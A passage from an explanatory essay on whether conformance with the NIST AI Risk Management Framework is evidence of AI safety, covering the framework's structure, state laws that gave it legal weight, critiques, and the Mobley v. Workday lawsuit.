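# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: does following it show that an AI system is safe?

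## What the framework contains and what NIST says it is for

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. Using it is voluntary, but companies say they follow it, and some laws give legal weight to doing so.

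Suppose a vendor bidding to supply a bank's customer-service chatbot says it "follows the NIST AI RMF". The bank has to decide what that claim shows, as does a regulator who reads the bid later. The vendor may mean that it has a risk committee and a set of written policies, or that its staff spent months trying to make the chatbot fail and could not. The framework allows for both, so what the claim shows depends on what the framework contains and how NIST wants people to use it.

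### Origin

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. As NIST describes the mandate, the agency had to work with the private and public sectors and make the framework voluntary. NIST issued a request for information in July 2021 and a concept paper that December, held three workshops, and took public comments on two drafts. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, an introductory page in NIST's AI Resource Center. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023, according to its main page on the subject, which has the same title.

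A text that so many parties can accept tends to be general. NIST also wanted the framework to be general so that it could serve organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The first half of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) supplies a vocabulary. Risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. A trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

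- Valid and reliable: the system does the job its makers intend, and keeps doing it over a given time and under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists unauthorised access, and it withstands or recovers from attacks and unexpected events.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can find out about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
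- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation looks for bias in data, in institutions and in human judgment, and reduces it.

Safety is one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST expects tradeoffs among them. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics and calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", but it leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment. Its definition of safety also depends on "defined conditions", which someone at the vendor or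 the bank has to specify.

### The Core, and one chatbot taken through it

The second half of the document contains the Core, a list of outcomes that an organisation should bring about. NIST groups the 72 numbered outcomes, called subcategories, into 19 categories, and the categories into four functions. The full wording is in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023).

| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
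|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN | Policies, roles, training, culture and supplier rules across the organisation | 6 | 19 |
| MAP | The purpose, users, setting, limits and likely impacts of a particular system | 5 | 18 |
| MEASURE | Testing the system and tracking its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| MANAGE | Deciding whether to deploy, which risks to treat first, and how to respond when something goes wrong | 4 | 13 |

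GOVERN applies to the whole organisation all the time. The other three functions can apply to a single system, and NIST expects most users to start with MAP once they have GOVERN in place. The bank's chatbot, which answers questions about fees, cards and disputed payments, is an example of what the subcategories involve in practice.

Under GOVERN 2.1, the organisation documents roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for AI risk, and makes them clear to its staff. For the chatbot, this would produce a short document naming who is responsible for its risks, who may take it offline, and whom a call-centre worker should ring when a customer reports that the chatbot invented a fee.

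MAP 2.2 concerns the limits of what a system knows and how people will use and oversee its output. Here the vendor would write down that the chatbot has the bank's published fee schedule up to a certain date, that it cannot access court rulings or tax records, and that a human agent takes over any disputed payment.

MEASURE 2.6 is the subcategory that deals most directly with safety. The organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it found under MAP. Before deployment, it has to demonstrate that the system is safe, that the system can fail safely, and that the residual risk (the risk left after measures to reduce it) stays within the organisation's risk tolerance. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its aims, and each organisation largely sets its own. Testers might ask the chatbot 500 questions outside its knowledge limits and count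 how often it makes up an answer instead of handing the customer to a person. The record is a test report that shows this count next to the limit the vendor had chosen.

MANAGE 2.4 calls for working mechanisms to override or switch off a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use, and for people to be responsible for those mechanisms. A vendor following it would build an off switch, give somebody the authority to use it, and ideally rehearse using it. The vendor would also log the reason whenever the switch was used.

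These records provide two kinds of evidence. The list of names under GOVERN 2.1 and the statement of limits under MAP 2.2 are process evidence, which covers what an organisation does, including its policies, assigned roles, reviews and records. The count of invented answers under MEASURE 2.6 is outcome evidence, which covers what a system does, such as test results, failure rates in use and incident records. MANAGE 2.4 can produce both, since a shutdown procedure describes the organisation and a log of actual shutdowns describes the chatbot.

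NIST explicitly asks the organisation to document something in about half of the Core's 72 subcategories. In three, all under MEASURE 2, it asks the organisation to demonstrate the system's performance in conditions like those of deployment (2.3), its validity and reliability (2.5), and its safety (2.6). Other subcategories, such as those on security (2.7) and bias (2.11), involve evaluations whose results would also be outcome evidence. NIST calls this work TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) and wants it done throughout a system's life. A vendor could still complete most of GOVERN and MAP without testing the actual system.

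### The Playbook

Each subcategory describes a result, with little guidance on how to achieve it. NIST therefore publishes the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each subcategory. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, describes the kind of actions suggested for MANAGE, such as putting resources into a meaningful structure for transparency and accountability, and documenting key activities.

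NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and says organisations can borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as suit them. NIST's *Playbook FAQ*, which dates from the drafting period, adds that the suggestions are not comprehensive and that NIST does not expect users to review them all. NIST kept them "specific but not too granular" to avoid being prescriptive. A vendor that adopted three suggestions and one that adopted nearly all of them could both truthfully say that they use the Playbook.

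### The Generative AI Profile

A Profile is a version of the framework fitted to a sector, a technology or a use. If the bank's chatbot runs on a large language model, it falls under the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024 in response to an executive order by President Biden. NIST published the full text as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024).

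The Profile opens with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, which a footnote roughly sorts into three groups. The first group is malfunctions of the model: confabulation (false statements made with confidence), dangerous, violent or hateful content, harmful bias or homogenisation, and problems with third-party components that nobody vetted or can trace. The second group is misuse, which includes help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, weakened information security, obscene or abusive imagery, and damage to information integrity, such as disinformation campaigns. NIST also puts "human-AI configuration" in this group, which covers problems such as users relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally entangled with it. The third group is risks to society at large, which include environmental impacts and intellectual property. Data privacy appears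 in all three groups.

NIST limited the list to risks that had empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This limit matters more each year. For example, the Profile's discussion of biological weapons relies on studies in which the language models of that time gave minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine.

After the risks come more than 200 suggested actions, by the count in *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online summary. Each action has an identifier that ties it to a subcategory. In GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for GOVERN, "1.3" is the subcategory, and "002" marks the second action under it. GOVERN 1.3 is the outcome that the organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management a system needs, given its risk tolerance. The action that serves it has these parts:

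- Establish "minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria".
- Review them as part of the policies, procedures and processes for approving deployment, the "go/no-go" decision.
- Make sure that the review processes and the approval thresholds reflect measurements of the system's capabilities and risks.

NIST tags the action with three of the twelve risks: weapons information, confabulation, and dangerous, violent or hateful content.

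For the chatbot, the vendor might decide not to launch if more than 1 in 100 test answers about fees are false. This is much more specific than GOVERN 1.3 alone, because the vendor can compare the test result with a threshold. But the action contains no number, so the vendor chooses the threshold, and a vendor that chose 1 in 10 would have carried out the action just as fully.

NIST also acknowledges that the Profile lists actions for only some of the subcategories, and it refers users to the framework and the Playbook for the rest. The coverage is partial because a public working group supplied much of the material and concentrated on four topics: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing, and incident disclosure.

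### No checklist and no pass mark

NIST gives consistent guidance across its documents on how to use the Core. Use is voluntary, and the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Organisations may select among the categories and subcategories or, if they have the capacity, apply them all. NIST presents both as proper ways to use the framework.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) had already said that the core "is not a checklist of actions to perform", and it favoured a catalogue of outcomes over uniform requirements. Alongside the Core and the Profiles, the paper proposed Implementation Tiers to help organisations judge and communicate whether their processes and resources were sufficient for the risks they faced. The tiers would have been the nearest thing to a grade, but version 1.0 has only the Core and the Profiles.

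Version 1.0 of the framework sets no pass mark, and NIST runs no certification scheme for it, as the compliance firm CompliancePoint also says in its guide, *NIST AI RMF 101*. The bank therefore cannot ask the vendor for a NIST certificate, but it can ask which of the 72 subcategories the vendor selected and why it left out the others. If the vendor left out MEASURE 2.6, it could truthfully say that it "follows the NIST AI RMF" even if it has never tested its chatbot for safety.

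An organisation that took the framework seriously would still sometimes have to withdraw a product. NIST writes that where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as severe harm already under way, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also writes that risk management needs accountability, culture and incentives, and that using the AI RMF "alone" will not supply them. In the same text, it promised to evaluate whether the framework works.

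### A text under revision

NIST calls the framework a living document. It numbers the versions, with 1.1 for a minor change and 2.0 for a major one, and had planned a formal review by 2028. The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* page, the plan tasked the agency with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says a revised version is already in progress. At the end of August 2026, the Playbook's page still carried a notice that the Playbook would be updated after the framework.

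In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a NIST concept note of 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced a Profile for critical infrastructure. They want it to guide operators towards specific practices and help them give developers and suppliers requirements that those firms can act on. Their examples include software agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails, and plant monitoring systems that watch for conditions outside the range in which engineers verified them. The note emphasises predictable behaviour, safe failure and rigorous TEVV, so the Profile would come closer than most of the Core to providing evidence of outcomes. So far, NIST has only stated its intent and asked for input. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own AI evaluations.

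Federal agencies have been told since September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so readers who look up these documents will find some odd wording. NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though it still lists the AI RMF under its old name, and a November bulletin from NIST (2026) refers to "SI systems".

The Action Plan's order could change the Core. GOVERN 3 is the clearest candidate because it opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". GOVERN 3.1 recommends diverse teams, including demographic diversity, and MAP 1.2 includes "demographic diversity" among the people who establish a system's context. MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability, is a less certain candidate because it does not mention climate change. No subcategory mentions misinformation. The Generative AI Profile does, under information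 integrity, but NIST describes the task as concerning version 1.0 of the framework, so it is unclear whether the Profile will change.

Deletions could also change the numbering. GOVERN 3.2 deals with human oversight of AI systems, although its category is about workforce diversity. If NIST removed the category and moved 3.2 elsewhere, the later GOVERN numbers might shift, and an old report that cites GOVERN 4.3 would then point to the wrong outcome. A claim of conformance (that an organisation's practices follow the framework) therefore needs a version number. The vendor's sentence in a 2024 bid can only refer to version 1.0, but the same sentence written after the revision appears could refer to either version.

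## The case that following the framework is evidence of safety

Suppose the chatbot vendor names the version it used and has done the work in good faith. Defenders of the framework hold that the bank has then learned something about the chatbot as well as the vendor's paperwork. They claim that this vendor is less likely to sell a harmful system than a similar vendor that did none of the work. An insurer similarly treats a clean driving record as a reason to expect fewer accidents.

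Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's programme on trustworthy AI, gave the official version of this view in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, her 2023 testimony to Congress. She called the framework a "flexible, structured, and measurable process" for dealing with AI risks throughout a system's life, and described finding and reducing risks as essential steps towards trustworthy systems. She also argued that accuracy figures alone cannot show whether an organisation should deploy a system, because people tolerate fewer errors as the possible harm grows. A bank's chatbot that gets 1 answer in 100 wrong may be good enough to give branch opening hours, but not to tell customers how long they have to report a stolen card. A test score doesn't mean much until somebody has worked out which questions customers will ask and how much a wrong answer could harm them.

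### From process to safety

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems often cause harm because nobody was responsible for a risk, nobody examined how people would use the system, or nobody watched it after release.
2. An organisation that follows the AI RMF has to deal with these gaps.
3. An organisation that deals with them prevents some harmful failures and stops others sooner.
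4. So an organisation that follows the AI RMF is less likely to field a harmful system.

NIST does not set out the argument like this, but version 1.0 contains material for every step. On the causes of harm, NIST points out that developers often do not know how customers will use a system, and that the organisation deploying it may not realise that its own use carries different risks. People may also assume that AI works well in every setting. If the vendor builds its chatbot for questions about fees, and the bank later puts it on the page where customers report stolen cards, each firm could assume that the other had checked this use. NIST gives reasons for this premise but no count of incidents, so it is plausible but unquantified.

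An organisation that uses the relevant parts of the Core cannot easily leave these gaps open. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. MAP 1.1 covers the system's purposes, users and settings. Under MAP 5.1, the organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, using sources such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. MEASURE 2.4 and MANAGE 4.1 cover monitoring after release, including ways to collect and evaluate user reports. In the example, work on MAP 1.1 should have drawn attention to the stolen-card page before launch. If it did not, the monitoring plan under MANAGE 4.1 should have got the first complaints to someone who could act on them.

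The argument is weakest in its step from dealing with a risk to reducing harm. MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. A vendor that documents a danger and accepts it may have followed the framework, but its chatbot is as dangerous as before. NIST writes cautiously that managing risks effectively "can lead to more trustworthy AI systems". The nine benefits it expects for users of the framework are all benefits to the organisation, such as explicit go/no-go decisions and more capacity for testing, and do not include a lower failure rate. Still, the argument requires only that dealing with risks tends to reduce harm. A firm that knows about a danger is better placed to reduce it than one that does not, and an executive who has to accept the danger in writing has a personal reason to get the decision right.

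### The subcategories that call for outcome evidence

Defenders have a stronger argument about organisations that apply the whole Core, although NIST leaves users free to select from it. Three subcategories are hard to satisfy with policies alone:

- MEASURE 2.3: the organisation measures performance or assurance criteria, and these are "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)".
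- MEASURE 2.6: the system is "demonstrated to be safe", and the safety metrics reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when the system fails.
- MANAGE 2.4: the mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system are "in place and applied".

Under MEASURE 2.3, the vendor would have to test the chatbot on questions like those from real customers, who misspell things, switch languages halfway through and paste in long complaints. Tidy questions written by the vendor's engineers would not be enough on their own. Under MEASURE 2.6, the vendor would also have to record how long its staff took to respond when the chatbot failed.

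Other subcategories make it harder to hide a weak test. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 1.3, it involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers", here the bank. A vendor that applied all 72 subcategories would therefore have a test report, a list of what it had not tested, and an account of the risk it was passing on.

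The bank should ask for all three documents, because no subcategory requires the vendor to publish them. At least as the framework is written, full use of the Core produces evidence about outcomes.

### What different claims disclose

A claim is good evidence of safety if vendors of safe products are much more likely to be able to make it than vendors of unsafe ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all vendors sell a safe chatbot. If 90% of the safe vendors say they follow the AI RMF, and 60% of the unsafe ones also do, the statement raises the chance that a chatbot is safe from 50% to 60%. Now suppose that 60% of the safe vendors, but only 10% of the unsafe ones, can produce a good test report from realistic conditions. A chatbot with such a report has an 86% chance of being safe.

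Claims of conformance can be sorted into four grades on this basis.

| Claim | What the bank learns | Could a vendor make it without testing the chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement that the vendor follows the AI RMF | That the vendor knows of the framework and says it uses it | Yes |
| Published mapping of the vendor's practices to subcategories | Which subcategories the vendor selected and what it did for each | Yes, but the gap at MEASURE 2.6 should show |
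| Outside attestation | That an assessor compared the vendor's practices with stated criteria | Yes, if the criteria cover only governance |
| Claim backed by published test results | How often the chatbot failed, and under what conditions | No |

A published mapping commits the vendor to specific statements, which a customer, a journalist or a former employee could show to be false if they were. A bare statement that the vendor follows the framework is so vague that hardly anything could contradict it.

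The Responsible AI Institute treats the framework as preparation for a stricter check. In *Understanding the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management*, Schwartz, Casovan and Shankar encourage organisations to use the AI RMF to prepare for product certification. They describe the institute's own certification as a measurable assessment of a specific use, with a stamp put on the product if it passes an independent audit. The institute also assesses whole organisations, and it has given the chip company AMD its Organizational AI Governance Verification Badge. The badge belongs in the third grade because, as its name indicates, it concerns how AMD governs AI, so somebody buying an AMD product would still want test results for that product.

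### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A company can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for running its AI work. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) says that accredited bodies grant the certification, which typically lasts three years with an annual audit. The standard has 38 controls under nine objectives.

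NIST doesn't define a passing standard for the AI RMF, so the assessor and the client have to decide what counts as following it, and two attestations may rest on quite different checks. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 at least start from the same published requirements.

The framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover many of the same topics. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's subcategories to the final draft of the ISO standard. All 59 subcategories in GOVERN, MAP and MEASURE have at least one counterpart in that draft. The match is looser for the subcategories most closely related to safety. MEASURE 2.6 describes a result, but the four counterparts NIST lists for it are activities: event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. For MEASURE 2.3, NIST lists only data quality plus operation and monitoring.

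Dhiman warns that crosswalks in general are incomplete and in places misleading, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and not a specific system. A certificate is better evidence than a bare statement about how the vendor works, because an accredited outsider has checked the vendor's processes, but the bank could still have no test results for the chatbot.

### Why legislators gave conformance legal weight

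Colorado legislators were willing to excuse some companies partly because they followed the framework. Their 2024 AI Act had companies use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The act also contained an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant escape liability by proving certain facts even if it broke the law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company had to show two things:

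- It "discovers and cures a violation" as a result of feedback that it encourages, adversarial testing or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), or an internal review.
- It "is otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It could instead use another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general had designated.

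The company bore the burden of proof. Following the AI RMF alone did not satisfy even the compliance half of the defence, because the legislators joined it to ISO/IEC 42001 with an "and". The pairing makes sense because the AI RMF has no pass mark, so it is hard to say what "compliance" with it would mean.

However good its policies were, a company could have used the defence only if it had found faults. This gave companies a reason to look for them, which corrected a bad incentive elsewhere in the act. A deployer that discovered that its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Without a defence, a company that searched hard for faults would have been gathering evidence against itself, and it could have avoided having anything to report by never looking. The compliance half of the defence did reward paperwork, because a company that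 found and fixed a fault could still lose the defence if it lacked the right management system.

Texas has a similar defence that names the Generative AI Profile. Governor Greg Abbott signed the law on 22 June 2025, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers the violation in one of four ways:

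- feedback from a developer, a deployer or somebody else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial or red-team testing
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Profile or of another recognised framework

The Profile matters only when a company finds the violation through internal review, since one that finds it by testing does not need to follow any framework. Legislators plausibly trusted test results on their own but wanted some assurance that an internal review was substantive. Unlike Colorado's defence, which required a cure, this one does not itself require the company to cure the violation. A separate provision bars the attorney general from suing a company that cures the violation within 60 days of notice and documents how. Penalties range from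 $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure.

A court would have trouble deciding what "substantially complies" means, because the chapter does not define the phrase and companies set their own thresholds under the Profile. The standard can also change without a vote in Texas, because any new version of the Profile that NIST issues would automatically apply.

The Texas defence is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because most of the law's prohibitions on companies require intent. For example, the law prohibits deploying a system that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice by accident would not break that rule, so its maker would not need a defence.

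Colorado has since dropped the idea. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It doesn't mention any NIST framework or offer a defence for following one. Instead, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company has 60 days after receiving notice to cure it, a provision that ends in 2030. Companies' new duties are mainly to tell consumers when automated tools influence important decisions about them, explain bad outcomes and offer human review.

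*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) traces the change to industry pushback, a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI, and Polis's complaint about a "complex compliance regime". Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, 2026). These complaints are about burden, not whether companies that follow the AI RMF build safer systems. The attorney general, who alone could enforce the 2024 act, had agreed to hold off while x.AI's case went ahead, so the defence probably never came before a court.

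## The case that following the framework says little about how a system behaves

Even if the chatbot vendor worked in good faith, critics can doubt that the bank has learned much about the chatbot. Under version 1.0, the vendor largely decides which subcategories to apply, how much risk to accept, which risks to measure, and who checks the work. Because of any one of these four decisions, a vendor could follow the AI RMF and still supply an unsafe chatbot.

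### Which subcategories to apply

NIST lets organisations apply the framework "based on their resources and capabilities", so a vendor short of money can skip the costly parts. Testing a chatbot usually costs more than writing a policy about it. The vendor could complete only GOVERN and MAP and truthfully say that it had applied more than half of the Core.

NIST does want the most thorough treatment for the highest risks. But the vendor judges which risks those are.

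### How much risk to accept

MEASURE 2.6 limits residual risk to the organisation's own risk tolerance, which the organisation determines and documents under MAP 1.5. NIST says that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and that organisations should follow any limit that a law or their sector already sets and define a "reasonable" one where no such limit exists.

In an invented example, two firms deploy the same chatbot, which gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 2,000 conversations. Each firm's chatbot has 200,000 conversations a month.

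| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 1 in 1,000 conversations | 1 in 10,000 conversations |
| Harmful answers tolerated per month | 200 | 20 |
| Harmful answers given per month | 100 | 100 |
| Residual-risk test in MEASURE 2.6 | Met | Failed |

Customers of both firms get the same 100 harmful answers. Firm B could also pass next month without changing the chatbot, by raising its tolerance to match firm A's. NIST expects tolerances to change over time, and no subcategory requires a firm to set its tolerance before it sees the test results.

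Something similar happened at Silicon Valley Bank, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI. The bank's stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would endanger its bond portfolio. Its risk department responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

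A tolerance expressed as a rate also does not limit the total number of harmful answers. If firm A's traffic grew tenfold, its chatbot would give 1,000 harmful answers a month and still pass.

The strongest objection to firm A in the framework's text is NIST's statement that deployment should stop where severe harms are already occurring. A hundred seriously harmful answers a month might well count as severe harm, but firm A decides whether they do unless a law or a regulator intervenes. NIST also concedes that there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable" while questions about how much risk to tolerate remain unresolved.

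### Which risks to measure

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation choosing what to measure should start with the most significant risks and properly document those that "will not – or cannot – be measured". A line in a document is enough in either case, though the two are very different. Perhaps nobody knows how to measure whether customers are coming to trust the chatbot too much. The vendor could easily measure how often it misleads customers who write in Spanish, but might choose not to.

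The provision makes sense because a framework that accepted only measurable risks would encourage firms to leave the others off the list. NIST points out that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risks, and that people can game or oversimplify the existing measures. It also warns that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. So if the vendor shares a complete file under MEASURE 1.1, the bank can learn which risks the vendor has not measured, but not how serious they are.

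An organization can also miss a risk before testing begins. MEASURE 2.6 covers safety risks "as identified in the MAP function", so testers may never check for a danger that nobody thought of at that stage.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) found another gap in its comments on the framework's second draft. MEASURE 2.3 recommended testing under conditions similar to deployment, but not checking whether those conditions still held. The ACLU's example was a model trained on shopping or commuting data from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which might fail badly afterwards without its operators knowing. The wording it criticised is still in version 1.0. MEASURE 2.4 now calls for monitoring the system in production, which would catch some of these failures, but only after they had begun.

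### Who checks the work

Under MEASURE 1.3, assessments can involve internal experts "and/or" independent assessors, so colleagues from another team are enough. NIST writes that independent review "can" make testing more effective and reduce conflicts of interest, but leaves the choice to the organisation. The organisation also consults users and affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Firm A could therefore also cite its high risk tolerance as a reason not to ask customers whether they find that tolerance acceptable.

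The ACLU objected to the "consultative" role that the draft gave affected communities. It wanted them to be key decision-makers, with the means to contest a system's decisions and get redress. It also complained that NIST wrote about the risk acceptable to "society" as if everyone in a society faced the same risks. In the invented example, the people who set firm A's risk tolerance probably don't receive the harmful answers themselves.

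NIST partly addressed the objection. MEASURE 3.3 in version 1.0 calls for a way for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. But the framework still describes these communities as an audience that "informs the primary audience", and the organisation makes the decisions.

The ACLU also called it "unrealistic" to expect a company to use a voluntary framework to decide whether to seek profit from a tool in which it has already invested. It argued that without a regulator or a binding agreement with a third party, incentives would continue to favour profit. NIST similarly concedes that using the AI RMF "alone" will not provide the right incentives.

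### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Kroll and colleagues have a more basic objection, which applies to test reports as much as to policies. They work from systems safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to the way people, machines and organisations interact. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, which can do harm even when every part works as designed. For example, the bank's chatbot might correctly tell a customer with a stolen card to ring the call centre when the call centre is closed for the night, as scheduled. Both would pass their own tests, but the card would stay active until morning.

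Good results on benchmarks for bias, safety or robustness are therefore necessary, they write, but "do not on their own establish safety". By that standard, a vendor that has done everything under MEASURE 2.6 but tested only the chatbot has not shown that its system is safe.

They also warn of symbolic compliance, in which firms adopt voluntary codes to appear safe but leave their core practices unchanged. They criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning auditing and documenting models without considering how this leads to safe outcomes. One of their examples is a model that hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used past healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Black patients in the US spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A firm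 like this could have listed bias under the framework's MAP function and still built the same model.

These warnings are about the AI industry in general, and Kroll and colleagues are milder about the AI RMF itself. They recognise that NIST tries to treat risk management as an activity of the whole organisation, which is close to what they want. But they worry that NIST also avoids prescribing anything, which leaves each user with a lot to interpret. The search for risks could then turn into "empty rituals" that make people feel a risk is under control when it isn't. They want organisations to build the framework's concerns into a management system that can find problems between the AI and its surroundings, and they say that few if any approaches in computing can currently do this. They think the framework raises the right concerns, but that neither documents nor model tests are enough to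 deal with them.

They also describe site reliability engineering, a discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Management commits in advance to a limit on failures such as downtime, known as an error budget, and delays new features if a service exceeds it. Managers can often override the limit, but the discipline deliberately makes this difficult. This example helps the framework's defenders because the self-set tolerance works, so firm A's choice of its own number is not a serious fault in itself. But Kroll and colleagues think it works because the firms have a long-term business interest in reliability. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, they argue, the commitment has to come from outside, for example from regulation.

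Their evidence is limited because they picked cases where something went wrong, which cannot show how many organisations with similar habits avoided disaster. Their standard of safety is also very strict: a system that causes harm is unsafe, however well it performs. By that standard the invented chatbot is unsafe at both firms, and so is almost any chatbot with 200,000 conversations a month. This doesn't help a bank choosing between two vendors, which needs to know which product does less harm.

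### Workday's claim and the Mobley lawsuit

Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, has made one of the more detailed public claims to follow the framework. *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, its case study on NIST's website, describes how the company matched its existing controls to the framework's subcategories and based new AI guidelines on them. Workday also documented who was responsible for AI risk, set up an advisory board of senior leaders, and gave developers and governance staff separate reporting lines. It says it uses the framework partly to "communicate the rigor of our AI governance approach" to customers.

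Workday later announced that Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had evaluated its "AI processes" against the AI RMF, and that Schellman had certified its programme to ISO 42001. According to the announcement, these evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI", including fairness testing. But the evaluations and Workday's published account of its practices concern governance, and don't report how its hiring tools treat different groups of applicants.

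That treatment is the subject of *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports the plaintiff's allegation that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him. He and other applicants want to sue on behalf of nationwide classes, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's employment law. These rulings decide whether the claims can proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

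Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November in which Workday denies responsibility, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says that for most of those who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. According to Workday, applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point against blaming the software for every rejection, but accounts from disappointed applicants cannot show whether the rejection rates differed. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

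Workday tested Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares a CV with a job posting, for bias. Its lawyers directed the testing, and the company restricted the results to people who needed them to give legal advice, according to the case record quoted in *Employment & Labor Law*. The plaintiffs asked for the data, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused the request because attorney-client privilege protects the data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

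Companies have ordinary legal reasons to keep such material private, so the secrecy doesn't show that the results were bad. But because of the privilege, an outsider may learn little from a truthful claim. Under MEASURE 2.11, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. Even if Workday had done this perfectly, a rejected applicant would know only that a test took place.

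The comparison between claim and product is loose. The proposed classes cover six years of applications, some made before NIST released the framework. Workday's claim is also about its own processes, while an applicant's outcome depends partly on how an employer set up the software. If Workday lost the case, its claim could still be true, and if it won because recruiters made the decisions, that would not show that the tools were fair. Determining whether the tools discriminate requires the test data and the hiring records.

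### Does the defenders' reply work?

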